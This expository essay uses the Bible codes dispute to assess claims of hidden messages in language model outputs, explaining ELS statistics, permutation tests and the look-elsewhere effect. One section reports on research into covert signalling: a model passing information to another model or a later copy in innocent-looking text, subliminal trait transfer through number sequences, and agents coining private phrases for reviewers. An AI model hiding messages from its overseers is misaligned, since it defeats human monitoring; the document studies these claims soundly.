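# What the Bible codes dispute teaches about claims of hidden messages in language model outputs

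## The Bible codes dispute and the claims now made about language models

The Bible codes are words that some readers claim to find in the Hebrew Bible by taking letters at regular intervals. Claims that scripture hides messages are old, but Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg (WRR) added an experiment with a numerical result. *Equidistant Letter Sequences in the Book of Genesis* (1994) reported that in the Hebrew text of Genesis, the names of famous rabbis lie unusually close to the dates of their birth or death, though the rabbis lived long after the book was written. In 1999 the journal that had published the paper published a rebuttal that attributed the result to the freedom WRR had in choosing their data and method.

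People now make similar claims about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Users interpret odd characters in an answer as secret marks, and newspapers report that machines talk to each other in private languages. Some of these claims are correct. Companies deliberately put hidden signals into generated text, and researchers have shown that one model can pass a trait to another through lists of numbers. The difficulty is telling which claims are sound.

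### Equidistant letter sequences

To look for a Bible code, a searcher removes all spaces and punctuation from the text, which leaves one long string of letters. The searcher then picks a starting letter and repeatedly jumps ahead by a fixed number of places. If the letters at those places spell a word, they form an equidistant letter sequence (ELS), and the fixed spacing is its skip. In a text of L letters, g₁g₂…g_L, an ELS of k letters with skip d consists of g_n, g_(n+d), g_(n+2d), …, g_(n+(k−1)d). If the skip is negative, the word runs backwards.

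The authors of the rebuttal, McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues (1999), in *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle*, took an English example from the manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed and injured people with bombs sent by post. The word "compatible" in his text contains "mail" at a skip of 2: coMpAtIbLe. A little earlier comes "bombs", at a skip of 161. Nobody would notice that in the plain string, but if one writes the manifesto in rows of 158 letters, each step of 161 places goes one row down and three columns to the right, and the word becomes a tidy diagonal just above "mail":

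```
. . . B . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . O . . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . M . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . . . . B . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . . . . . . . S . .
. . M . A . I . L . . . . . . . . .
```

McKay and colleagues invite readers to find the slogan "Free Ted!" in the same small rectangle. "Free" runs through the words "effort hence" at a skip of 3 (eFfoRt hEncE), and "Ted" runs parallel to "bombs", also at a skip of 161.

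Kaczynski presumably planted none of this. The searcher chose the row length of 158, and a different length would have scattered the diagonal. WRR accepted that such arrays turn up in any sufficiently long text. They claimed only that in Genesis, ELSs for related words form compact groups more often than they would by chance. Because this claim is about frequency, no single array can establish it, however striking.

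### The 1994 paper, the bestseller and the rebuttal

McKay and colleagues reconstruct the history from preprints and letters. The idea of using rabbis dates from about 1985. A first preprint, with a list of 34 rabbis, appeared in 1986, and a second, with 32 others, in 1987. Around 1988 WRR submitted a shortened version to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which rejected it after considerable argument. *Statistical Science*, a review journal for statisticians, published a revised version in August 1994 with results for the second list only. The abstract gives the significance of the effect as 0.00002. The usually quoted figure of 1 in 60,000 is the same result with less rounding.

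Robert Kass, the journal's editor, wrote in a short introduction that the referees were "baffled" because they did not believe that Genesis could refer to people born so much later, yet the effect had survived WRR's further checks. He offered the paper to readers as a "challenging puzzle".

Many people outside statistics took publication for endorsement. Kass has since objected to this more than once. In *Bible Codes*, a statement on his university web page, he writes that he never thought, "even for a moment", that the results were anything but coincidence, probably caused by a subtle flaw in the method. He adds that the referees thought carefully about possible errors, but nobody tried to reanalyse the data independently. His later account is firmer than the 1994 note, and someone who had read only the word "baffled" could understandably have missed how little the referees believed. The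 lack of reanalysis matters more than the tone, because it means the paper passed peer review without any outsider recomputing the result.

Michael Drosnin, a former reporter for the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, published *The Bible Code* in 1997. The book contained what Bible Review's *The Bible Code* (1997) called "Nostradamus-like warnings" of earthquakes in Los Angeles and nuclear annihilation. By mid-September it had spent 13 weeks on the *New York Times* bestseller list, according to the Christian Research Institute's *Back to the Future?* (1997). Drosnin reprinted the 1994 paper in full, and McKay and colleagues suggested that this may have made it the most printed scientific paper of all time. By 1999 they had counted at least eight books and three television documentaries on the codes, and people could buy software to search for codes at home.

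Gay (1997) reported in *Cracking the Bible Code* that Rips issued a statement from Israel in June 1997, affirming his belief in a code in the Torah but denying that he had worked with Drosnin. WRR had a list of names and dates and a calculation, whereas Drosnin presented letter arrays like the "mail" and "bombs" examples, which other people were soon producing from other books. Drosnin's arrays still gained public credibility from WRR's calculation.

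The rebuttal, by Brendan McKay, Dror Bar-Natan, Maya Bar-Hillel and Gil Kalai, appeared in the journal's May 1999 issue. Four senior statisticians reviewed it for the journal, according to the announcement *Statistical Science publishes Bible Codes Refutation* on McKay's website. McKay and his colleagues asked whether exploiting the freedom left in the experiment could be enough to produce a tiny significance level, and whether there was any sign that somebody had done so. To answer the first question, they drew up a rival list of rabbis' names that gave an equally impressive result in a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace*. Their evidence on the second was circumstantial. They changed small, seemingly arbitrary details of WRR's experiment one at a time, and the result got weaker in the great majority of cases. They called whatever process had fitted the data to the result "tuning", and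 declined to speculate about whether anyone did it knowingly.

Kass also introduced this paper, and the Institute of Mathematical Statistics' press release *Bible Codes Mystery Explained* (1999) includes his full note. He found the explanations "very convincing" and familiar in outline: WRR had not specified their search tightly enough, and the forms of words they chose had in effect "tuned" their method to their data, which invalidated the test. He concluded that it appeared the puzzle "has been solved".

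### What the 1 in 60,000 refers to

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that any pattern is due to chance. For WRR this meant, roughly, that the rabbis' names lie no closer to their own dates than to the dates of other rabbis. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Suppose someone claims to be able to make a coin land heads and then throws ten heads in ten tosses. The probability of this with a fair coin is 1 in 1,024, so the p-value is about 0.001. WRR calculated their p-value, 1 in 60,000, by comparing the real pairing of names and dates with a large number of random re-pairings.

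A p-value of 1 in 60,000 is the probability of the data if the null hypothesis is true. It is not the probability of the null hypothesis, let alone of one particular rival, so it does not mean that the odds are 60,000 to 1 in favour of a code. McKay and colleagues were willing, for the sake of argument, to reject WRR's null hypothesis and agree that something interesting was going on, but they disagreed with WRR about what it was.

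The calculation also assumes that the researchers would have run the same test on the same data whatever they had found. Kass compared this to clinical trials, which need a strict protocol because every departure from it creates more chances to find a surprising pattern, and the p-value doesn't account for them. For example, the coin-thrower who discards two bad runs without mentioning them still reports the probability of the good run as 1 in 1,024, even though there were three chances to get it.

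### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes the probability of each token that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark, and each has its own number in the model's vocabulary. Given "The capital of Germany is", a model assigns most of the probability to "Berlin" and a little to many other tokens. The program then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token. Because sampling is random, the same question can get a different answer each time.

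The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that developers adjust during training. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller collection of examples, to give it a skill or a style. Developers often leave the original weights unchanged and train only a small correction to them. This method, called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), takes less computing power. In reinforcement learning, another form of training, the model produces answers, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and the weights are adjusted to make similar answers more likely.

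The Bible codes are a useful comparison because anyone who searches a lot of text and decides along the way what counts as a find can make the same error, which McKay and colleagues analyzed in unusual detail. The comparison is weakest on replication, because Genesis is a single fixed text, whereas anyone with access to a language model can sample it again and check whether the pattern recurs.

### Five things that people call a hidden message

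The phrase "hidden message" covers claims that have little in common, and evidence that would settle one may be irrelevant to another.

A hidden message, in the plain sense, is content that somebody puts into a text and that somebody else who knows the rule can take out. Steganography is the craft of doing this so that nobody else suspects the message is there. The Bible codes, if they existed, would be hidden messages in this sense. The simplest case with a language model is a poem whose lines, at the user's request, begin with the letters of a name. A more worrying case would be a model that passed information to another model, or to a later copy of itself, in text that looks innocent to the people who check it.

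A different case is a convention shared by agents, which are language models that work through many steps on their own, often in groups and with some record of what happened before. In September 2026 an experiment called Emergence World, which followed eight small populations of agents over days and weeks, led to headlines such as Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026). *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026) gives a less dramatic account. Some agents began to call independent reviewers "cold hands", and others used "the ledger remembers" to warn that an agent's earlier conduct would count against it later. Each phrase started with a single agent and spread to the rest, who soon used it without explanation, much as people in an office do. Baronchelli, who has studied how such conventions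 grow for twenty years, points out that the experiment did not show a new language or deliberate concealment. The experimenters also ran each world only once, so how reliably such phrases arise is unknown.

A watermark is a signal that a developer builds into generated text so that software can later identify its origin. In a simple version, a secret key makes some tokens slightly more likely to be chosen. A human reader sees nothing odd, but a program with the key can count the favoured tokens and work out whether there are more than chance would explain. Google DeepMind builds its SynthID watermark into the Gemini app's text generation. Such a mark is hidden and deliberate, but it need not convey anything beyond the origin of the text. More watermarks are likely. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) gives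 2 August 2026 as the date for the transparency duties under the European Union's AI Act. Digital Watch's *EU publishes the final Code for labelling AI-generated content* explains that the voluntary code accompanying those duties covers machine-readable marks in text.

Some output also carries a statistical trace that nobody intended. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a "teacher" model to favour a particular animal or tree, such as owls, and had it write only sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on those numbers. When asked for its favourite, the student named the teacher's animal or tree over 60% of the time, against 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). This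 effect, called subliminal learning, occurs only when teacher and student start from the same model or from closely matched ones. How widely it occurs is in dispute. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that in small, openly available models the effect depends on the settings of the LoRA correction and disappears when training adjusts all the weights. They could not examine the procedure behind OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where the effect had been more dependable, so it is unclear whether their finding applies to the larger models.

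Last, a pattern can be an accident of data or software. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers. A reader looking for hidden messages could have taken this for one. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. That personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", because a scoring rule in its training happened to favour metaphors with creatures in them. The habit then spread to answers outside that personality.

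Outsiders can easily confuse accidental patterns with watermarks. In 2025 Rumi Technologies noticed that two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, were putting narrow no-break spaces, which look like ordinary spaces on screen, into longer texts. Aragon Research's *Unseen Marks* recounts that Rumi took the characters for a watermark, while OpenAI told Rumi they were a "quirk of large-scale reinforcement learning". The article counters that the placement was too systematic to be random. That is probably right, but a pattern that isn't random can still be unintended, as the goblins were at OpenAI.

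## How the 1994 test worked and where it was weak

Witztum and colleagues compare the search for related ELSs in Genesis to judging whether a text in a foreign language is meaningful when the reader knows only a few of its words. Finding "umbrella" proves nothing, but if "umbrella" keeps turning up near "rain", and "hammer" near "anvil", the text probably means something. To test this idea, they needed a list of related words, a measure of the distance between two words, a way to combine many distances into one number, and a standard for calling that number unusually small.

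### The rabbis and the word pairs

The published result concerns 32 rabbis, paired with their dates of death or, in some cases, birth. Each has an entry of one and a half to three columns in a Hebrew encyclopedia of eminent Jewish figures that mentions such a date. Hebrew can write numbers with letters, so a day and month such as 12 Kislev form a short string that can occur as an ELS, just as a word can.

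Most of the rabbis had several names or titles, called appellations. The list gives each rabbi between one and eleven, 102 in all, and how they were chosen later became the main point of dispute. Each date appears in up to six forms, which differ roughly as "May 1st" differs from "1st of May". Pairing every appellation with every form of the same rabbi's dates produces about 300 word pairs. *On the Witztum-Rips-Rosenberg Sample of Nations* (Bar-Natan, McKay and Sternberg, 1998) reports that only 163 of these pairs yield a distance, because some of the words have no suitable ELS in Genesis.

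### Measuring the distance between two words

WRR wrote the text in rows of equal length, as in the example from the Unabomber's manifesto, and joined the right edge of the page to the left edge to form a cylinder. The letters spiral down the cylinder, so an ELS that runs off one edge continues from the other.

For two ELSs on such a cylinder, WRR added the squared distances between neighbouring letters of the first ELS, between neighbouring letters of the second, and between the two letters at which the ELSs come closest. A small total means that both words are compact and lie near each other. In the manifesto, with rows of 158 letters, neighbouring letters of "bombs" are one row and three columns apart, which gives 1² + 3² = 10. Neighbouring letters of "mail" are two columns apart, which gives 2² = 4. The two words come closest at the "m" of "bombs" and the "l" of "mail", which are three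 rows and one column apart, which gives 3² + 1² = 10. The total is 24.

WRR divided each of the two skips by each whole number from 1 to 10, rounded the results, and used them all as row lengths. For "bombs", with its skip of 161, this gives 161, 81, 54 and seven shorter lengths, but not 158. In rows of 161, "bombs" runs straight down the page, but "mail" sits ten columns to the side and the total rises from 24 to 106. WRR took the reciprocal of the total (1/24 or 1/106 here) for every row length and added these up, so a single compact arrangement contributes a lot to the sum.

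A word usually has many ELSs. WRR considered only those with fairly small skips, and set the limit for each word so that about ten would be expected in a random text with the same letter frequencies. They also gave more weight to an ELS if it had the smallest skip of any ELS of that word over a large part of the text. In their example, the ELS for *patish* ("hammer" in Hebrew) has the smallest skip in all of Genesis, and the one for *sadan* ("anvil") has the smallest in a stretch covering 71% of the book. They added the weighted results for all pairs of ELSs to get one closeness score for the two words.

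That score means little on its own, because words made of common letters have more ELSs and therefore more chances to lie close together. WRR dealt with this by comparing each pair of words with slightly misspaced versions of the same pair, in which each of the last three spacings may be up to two places too long or too short. For example, a five-letter word with a skip of 100 normally occupies positions n, n+100, n+200, n+300 and n+400, while one misspaced version occupies n, n+100, n+201, n+301 and n+399. Each of the three spacings can take five values, so there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 patterns, one of which is the exact ELS.

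WRR calculated the closeness score for every pattern, applying the same pattern to both words. The distance c(w, w′) between words w and w′ is the share of patterns that score at least as high as the exact one, including the exact one. It is 1/125 if exact spacing scores higher than all the others and 1 if it scores lowest. If fewer than ten patterns yield a score, or exact spacing doesn't yield one, the pair has no distance. Bar-Natan and colleagues give the example of Rabbi Shlomo Luria, who died on 12 Kislev. One of his appellations has a distance of 4/125 from that date, so exact spacing ranked fourth.

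The comparison is a good idea in principle. The misspaced versions contain the same letters at nearly the same intervals, so common letters should help them as much as they help the exact ELS. But McKay and colleagues call the whole definition "a tortuous process involving many arbitrary decisions", and they had trouble repeating it. WRR promised enough detail in the 1994 paper for readers to repeat the computations precisely, but they could not supply their original programs. Neither the programs they distributed later nor the critics' own versions consistently reproduced the published figures. The critics used the earliest program available and kept its half-dozen or so programming errors. That program exactly reproduced the 1994 histograms for one control text.

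### From 163 distances to one number

WRR combined the distances in two ways. The first, P1, depends on how many of them are small. If there are N distances, of which m are at most 0.2, then

```
P1 = sum, for i from m to N, of  C(N, i) × (1/5)^i × (4/5)^(N−i)
```

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of N. This would be the probability of getting m or more small distances if every distance were an independent random number, spread evenly between 0 and 1.

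The second, P2, uses the product of all the distances. Writing X for that product and ln for the natural logarithm,

```
P2 = X × sum, for i from 0 to N−1, of  (−ln X)^i / i!
```

On the same assumptions, this would be the probability that the product of N random numbers is X or less. For both statistics, a smaller value means the words are closer together overall.

If four distances are 0.01, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6, one of them is at most 0.2, so P1 is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 0.59. Their product is 0.0018, which makes P2 about 0.12. If the first distance were 0.2 instead of 0.01, P1 would stay the same but P2 would rise to 0.57. P2 therefore depends heavily on how small the smallest distances are.

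McKay's *Brief notes on Gans' Primer* quotes figures for the 32 rabbis that put the number of small distances 6.15 standard deviations above the expected number. That works out to 64 of the 163 distances, compared with about 33 expected. P2 was 1.15 × 10⁻⁹, or roughly one in a billion.

WRR's first preprints mistakenly presented such values as probabilities. If two word pairs share an appellation, both distances depend on where the ELSs of that appellation fall, so the distances are not independent. In the 1994 paper, WRR used P1 and P2 only as measures of closeness. They then recalculated both without the appellations of the form "Rabbi X" to get P3 and P4.

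### The permutation test

To decide whether a value of P2 was surprisingly small, WRR therefore compared it with the values from random re-pairings of the names and dates. As a small invented example, suppose there are four names, A to D, each with a single date. The true pairs are A with date 1, B with date 2, C with date 3 and D with date 4, and the distances are as follows.

| | Date 1 | Date 2 | Date 3 | Date 4 |
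|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to give each name a different date. Every pairing involves four distances, so ranking the pairings by P2 is the same as ranking them by the product. The true pairing gives 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.0018. These are all 24 products, from smallest to largest within each row:

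| Date given to A | Products of the six pairings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0018 (true pairing), 0.0032, 0.0043, 0.0043, 0.0045, 0.0073 |
| 2 | 0.0270, 0.0288, 0.0486, 0.0540, 0.0648, 0.0768 |
| 3 | 0.0144, 0.0252, 0.0324, 0.0336, 0.0384, 0.0648 |
| 4 | 0.0420, 0.0432, 0.0448, 0.0480, 0.0972, 0.1152 |

The true pairing has the smallest product of the 24 possible pairings, so its permutation rank is 1/24, or about 0.04. This is the strongest result possible with four names.

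There are 32! ways to pair the 32 rabbis with the dates, a 36-digit number, so WRR took a random sample of 999,999 pairings and added the true one to make a million. Among these, the true pairing ranked 453rd on P1, 5th on P2, 570th on P3 and 4th on P4. In *The Torah Codes*, Bar-Hillel, Bar-Natan and McKay describe the procedure as a race between a million lists. They point out that most of the rabbis were closer to some other rabbi's date than to their own. The true pairing did well overall because some of its distances were very small.

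WRR could not simply report the best of the four ranks, because four statistics give four chances of a lucky result. Under the Bonferroni inequality, the probability that at least one of four ranks is as small as some value is at most four times that value. The best rank was 4 in a million, so the upper limit is 16 in a million, or 1 in 62,500, which is where the 1 in 60,000 comes from.

Only three random pairings in the sample scored better than the true one on P4, so the estimate of its rank was rough. McKay and colleagues repeated the calculation with 200 million random pairings and got a rank of about 0.7 in a million, which is better for WRR than the published figure.

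WRR also tested the same names and dates in six control texts. These were the opening of a Hebrew *War and Peace*, the Book of Isaiah, and four versions of Genesis with the letters, words or verses in random order. The best rank in any of them was about 0.21, which is unremarkable even before the Bonferroni correction.

### A null hypothesis that depends on the word list

The permutation test assumes that, if there is no code, the true pairing of names and dates is equally likely to take any rank from first to last. This is reasonable as long as nobody knows what is on the list. Once the names and dates are fixed, however, some pairings are more likely than others to rank high, for reasons unrelated to Genesis.

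One reason is that the pairings contain different numbers of word pairs. Suppose one rabbi has two appellations and a date with three forms, while another has ten appellations and a date with six. The true pairing gives 2 × 3 + 10 × 6 = 66 word pairs. Exchanging the dates gives 2 × 6 + 10 × 3 = 42. McKay and colleagues found that the true pairing on WRR's list has more word pairs than about 98% of all pairings, and this would be so whatever text one searched. The formula for P2 accounts correctly for the number of distances only if the distances are independent, and they are not. Pairings also differ in how they match long words with short ones and common letters with rare ones.

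McKay and colleagues compare this to a long jump contest on a gusty day. Every athlete has the same chance of a helpful wind, so the contest is fair in one sense, but the wind may decide the result, and the winner may not be the best jumper. Similarly, an excellent rank in the permutation test may partly reflect uninteresting properties of the word list, although WRR presented it as a property of Genesis.

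It is hard to say how much this matters. Harold Gans, a former mathematician at the US National Security Agency who defended the codes, repeated Witztum's argument that if having many word pairs is an unfair advantage, one can correct for it by comparing the true pairing only with pairings that have at least as many. The true pairing's rank on P4 then improves from 72 to 28 in 100 million. McKay replied that this does not show whether the true pairing had an advantage over the great majority of pairings, which have fewer word pairs, because adding word pairs need not always shift the result in the same direction.

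The reply is logically correct, but McKay had tried a more direct check in a 1997 draft. According to Gans, McKay compared the true pairing only with others that had exactly the same number of word pairs, and its rank on P2 was 127 in a million. That is about 25 times weaker than the published rank, but still small enough to need explaining. A later draft left the figure out and mentioned possible errors in the data, so the figure deserves limited trust. It suggests that the number of word pairs contributed to the published rank but was not the main cause.

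Under the null hypothesis, the ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and there is better evidence that they are not. When McKay scrambled the letters of the dates, so that the rabbis' names were paired with nonsense, the ranks were so uneven that the probability of this by chance was nominally 3 in a trillion. Gans had run a similar check 30 times on his own experiment, which paired the rabbis with cities, and found nothing unusual. Bar-Natan and colleagues found uneven ranks again with WRR's later list of biblical nations. They tested 136 sets of related words on ten scrambled versions of Genesis. The ranks were close to even in some versions and leaned heavily towards one end in others. That list was a harder case for the method because many of its paired words share letters by construction.

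None of these checks measures how often the method produces an extremely small rank by accident. A bias that hardly affects a rank of 0.2 could make a rank of one in a million many times more common, or it could have no effect on it. McKay concedes that nobody had run enough trials to find out. He also points out that physicists require a "five-sigma" result for important discoveries, one that chance would produce about once in 3 million trials, yet a surprising number of these results have turned out to be false alarms. The calculated odds assume that the statistical model is exactly right, and when the odds are that long, a very small error in the model can matter a great deal.

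### A result that rests on four rabbis

P2 and P4 multiply the distances, so a few very small ones can outweigh all the others. When McKay and colleagues removed the four rabbis who contributed most, the result weakened from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 30. These four were historically no more important than the others. One of the 102 appellations improved the result by a factor of 10 on its own. Removing the five most influential weakened it by a factor of 860, to about 1 in 70.

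The same is true of the example with four names. The true pairing succeeds almost entirely because the distance between A and date 1 is only 0.01. If that distance were 0.4 and the other fifteen stayed the same, the product for the true pairing would be 0.072. Fifteen other pairings would then have smaller products, and the true pairing's rank would go from 1/24 to 16/24.

Four rabbis can be enough to produce a strong result, even on a list of 32. Suppose those four are extremely close to their own dates and to nobody else's. A random pairing can then match the true one only if it leaves all four with their own dates, which has a probability of 1 in 32 × 31 × 30 × 29, or about 1 in 860,000. The list would therefore finish near the top in a sample of a million even if the other 28 rabbis were entirely ordinary.

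Taking out the strongest cases weakens almost any finding, so this doesn't prove that the result was false. WRR never claimed that every rabbi's name appears near his own date, and a real code might show up clearly for some people and not for others. But whoever compiled the list could change the result enormously by including or omitting a handful of spellings, even unintentionally. An experiment like this therefore needs firmer rules about its data than one in which each case counts for about the same.

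### The test that Diaconis proposed

The permutation test in the 1994 paper was not quite the one that Persi Diaconis, a leading critic, had asked for. Diaconis, then professor of statistics at Harvard, examined the work when WRR submitted it to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In 1990 he described a test to Robert Aumann, the Academy member handling the paper. It uses a table with 32 rows and 32 columns, where each cell contains a single number that sums up the distances between all the appellations of one rabbi and all the dates of another. The test shuffles the columns and compares the totals. The example with four names has this form.

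In Diaconis's version, every pairing has exactly 32 numbers, so the true pairing gains nothing from having more word pairs, and a rabbi with eleven appellations counts no more than a rabbi with one. WRR instead pooled all the word pairs. Diaconis did not notice the difference, and for years neither did Aumann, who was sympathetic to WRR's work. In a recorded interview that McKay quotes, Aumann attributed the published method to WRR, saying "it's really they who suggested it", and agreed there had been a misunderstanding. Gans disputed this account and argued from the letters that Diaconis had approved the published test.

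McKay and colleagues ran two versions of Diaconis's test, one using the average distance in each cell and the other using the smallest. Both gave results hundreds of times weaker than WRR's. According to Gans, Diaconis had set 1 in 1,000 as the threshold for publication. A result 250 times weaker than WRR's rank of 4 in a million would be right at that threshold, so the choice between WRR's test and Diaconis's could have decided whether the paper passed.

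Gans reasonably objected that averaging a tiny distance with a large one gives an unremarkable number, which could hide a real effect. McKay had once tried averaging the logarithms of the distances, which gives small values much more influence, and the rank came out at 8 in a million, close to the published result. McKay answered that he could invent hundreds of methods that give strong results and hundreds that don't, and that Diaconis had specified only the two in the rebuttal, the smallest distance by letter and the average by telephone. That settles which version the critics should have reported. The logarithmic average still matters, because it shows that reducing each pair of rabbis to one number does not by itself remove the effect. The outcome depends on how one combines the distances, and the idea of a code doesn't determine how to do that.

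McKay and colleagues said these problems might be serious, but that they could not show that the problems adequately explained the result. This may be because WRR got an ordinary rank when they used the same names and dates on *War and Peace*, where the true pairing has the same surplus of word pairs and P2 is just as sensitive to a few small distances. Six control texts are too few to rule out a rare accident, and McKay thought the faults had probably contributed. But the faults do not explain why this list of names did so well in Genesis and in none of the control texts.

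## Why patterns turn up when there are many places to look

The most common objection to the Bible codes is that a long text contains so many ELSs that a patient searcher will find almost any short word somewhere. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. The more places people search, the greater the chance of a striking result in at least one of them, even if there is nothing to find. The objection is right about most published codes, and the effect can be quantified. But WRR knew about it and designed their experiment to avoid this problem.

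### Counting the possible sequences

Take a text of L letters and a word of k letters. With a skip of d, the last letter of the word lies (k − 1)d places after the first, so the first letter can stand at any of L − (k − 1)d positions. A skip of 1 is ordinary reading, so the count starts at 2. There are D − 1 skips from 2 to D, and their average is (D + 2)/2, which gives (D − 1) × (L − (k − 1)(D + 2)/2) possible ELSs. Words may also run backwards, and this doubles the number:

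```
possible ELSs = (D − 1) × (2L − (k − 1)(D + 2))
```

The formula holds as long as the longest ELS still fits into the text.

The word HIDDEN has six letters. In 100,000 letters of English, or roughly 20,000 words, with skips up to 1,000, there are 999 × (200,000 − 5 × 1,002) = 194,795,010 possible positions for it. About 6.1% of the letters in English text are H, 7.0% are I, 4.3% are D, 12.7% are E and 6.7% are N. The letters of an ELS mostly come from unrelated words, so one can treat them as independent and multiply their frequencies:

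```
0.061 × 0.070 × 0.043 × 0.043 × 0.127 × 0.067 = 0.000000067
```

Each position therefore has a chance of about 6.7 in 100 million of spelling HIDDEN. With 195 million positions, the word should turn up about 13 times in a text with no hidden message. The chance that it doesn't turn up at all is about 1 in 500,000. A searcher who raises the limit on the skip from 1,000 to 10,000 can expect about 100 hits.

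The numbers for the Bible are larger. In *A Skeptical Look at The Torah Codes*, the mathematician Barry Simon, an Orthodox Jew, estimates that the Torah, the first five books of the Bible, contains about 3 billion ELSs with skips up to 5,000. The formula gives 2.9 billion for a six-letter word in the Torah's 304,805 letters. Simon writes that a short word is easy to find among so many.

In one of the oldest finds, from the 1940s, Rabbi Chaim Weissmandl noticed that the first T in Genesis, followed by every 50th letter after it, spells TORH, the Hebrew for Torah. Bar-Hillel and colleagues report that TORH occurs 56,769 times as an ELS in Genesis, so finding it there is no surprise. Nobody had said in advance that the word should start at the first T, or that the gap between its letters should be 49, a significant number in Judaism. These details make the find seem more remarkable, but a start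 at the last T or a gap of seven letters would probably have impressed people too, and the list of such details has no obvious end.

### How Drosnin searched

The main example in Drosnin's book was an array containing the name of Yitzhak Rabin, the Israeli prime minister murdered in 1995. The name appears in the Torah at a skip of 4,772 and crosses a phrase that Drosnin translated as "assassin who will assassinate". Schmeh (2011), in *Are there hidden messages in the Bible*, points out that Drosnin searched for whatever expressions came to mind and that nobody knows how many he tried without success.

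First, Drosnin could choose the word and its spelling. Hebrew usually omits vowels, so "Yitzhak Rabin" has only eight letters. If all 22 Hebrew letters were equally common, this name should occur about 0.24 times in the Torah, counting every possible skip in both directions. The surname alone has four letters and should occur about 130,000 times. Real letter frequencies would change both figures, but the difference between them is too large for this to matter much. Finding the full name took some luck, but Drosnin could have written about any other politician, war or disaster, and if a full name failed he could have tried a surname, a nickname or a date.

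Simon gives an example of how the choice of spelling can help produce a match even for an ordinary word. In one published array, "Chanukah" lies near the name of the dynasty founded by the Maccabees. The array uses one of two possible Hebrew spellings and adds the letter for "the" in front. Without that letter, the word is still an ELS, but it is no longer the occurrence with the smallest skip. The more careful code researchers use only the smallest skip, which removes a good deal of freedom, but Drosnin sometimes used others.

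Once a name has turned up, the searcher can look around it for related words. Suppose HIDDEN runs down the page in a block of 20 rows and 20 columns. The block has 17,556 ways to place four letters at equal distances along a straight line, counting both directions. Each has about a 1 in 87,000 chance of spelling CODE, so CODE should appear in about one block out of five. A searcher who would accept any of ten words as common as CODE can expect to find an average of two per block, and there are 13 blocks to search. The searcher can also change the row length, which puts different letters next to each other, and search again.

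The eight letters of Rabin's name also fall in eight separate passages of the Torah, any of which might contain a suitable phrase in its ordinary text. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1999), in *Madness in the Method*, object that Drosnin, who doesn't speak Hebrew, used a doubtful translation where the Jerusalem Bible has "a man ... who had killed". Even in Drosnin's version, the array would fit a prophecy that Rabin would assassinate somebody.

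Drosnin's strongest point is that he found the array in 1994, before Rabin's murder. Schmeh considers his attempt to warn Rabin unproven, but Bar-Hillel and colleagues accept that reliable witnesses confirm it. Drosnin warned that Rabin was in real danger and that the danger could be averted. Many Israelis shared this fear, and the warning would have fit either outcome. His later predictions are a better test of the method. In his second book, published in 2002, Drosnin predicted a nuclear holocaust for 2006. His third, published in 2010, included the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 and the financial crisis of 2007, neither of which he had mentioned in the second.

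Such searches can make a result look far less likely than it was. Simon imagines a computer that repeats a test until it has succeeded three times. The test succeeds by chance once in a thousand tries, so this takes about 3,000 tries on average. Someone who reports only the three successes and multiplies their probabilities gets one in a billion. The searcher need not intend to deceive, because people who look for an unknown code have to experiment.

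### Assassinations in *Moby Dick*

Drosnin told *Newsweek* in 1997 that he would believe his critics when they found a message about the assassination of a prime minister in *Moby Dick*. McKay searched Herman Melville's novel and produced a whole series of arrays about murdered politicians. He gives the spellings and positions in *Moby Dick Assassination details*, so anyone with the text can check them. These are some of the names:

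| Person | Spelling | Skip |
|---|---|---|
| Indira Gandhi, prime minister of India | IGANDHI | 102,857 |
| Engelbert Dollfuss, chancellor of Austria | DOLLFUSS | 19,000 |
| John F. Kennedy | KENNEDY | 13,798 |
| Martin Luther King | MLKING | −26,026 |
| Abraham Lincoln | LINCOLN | −1,450 |
| Yitzhak Rabin | RABIN | −4 |
| Michael Drosnin | MDROSNIN | −25,936 |

The last S of DOLLFUSS falls inside the word "assassins" in Melville's text. In the array for Martin Luther King, the letters TENN and GUN appear near his name, and he was shot in Tennessee. The array for Drosnin "predicts" his murder in the same style as the array he made for Rabin.

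McKay used the same freedoms as Drosnin. He included initials for Gandhi, King and Drosnin but not for Kennedy, Lincoln or Rabin, and his skips range from four letters to more than a hundred thousand. If any skip is allowed, a text of 920,000 letters, slightly shorter than *Moby Dick*, has about 141 billion places for a seven-letter word. Given the letter frequencies of English, KENNEDY should occur about 70 times. Even with skips no larger than 4 in either direction, RABIN should occur about twice in a book of this length, though McKay's example at a skip of −4 looks more deliberate because its letters are so close together.

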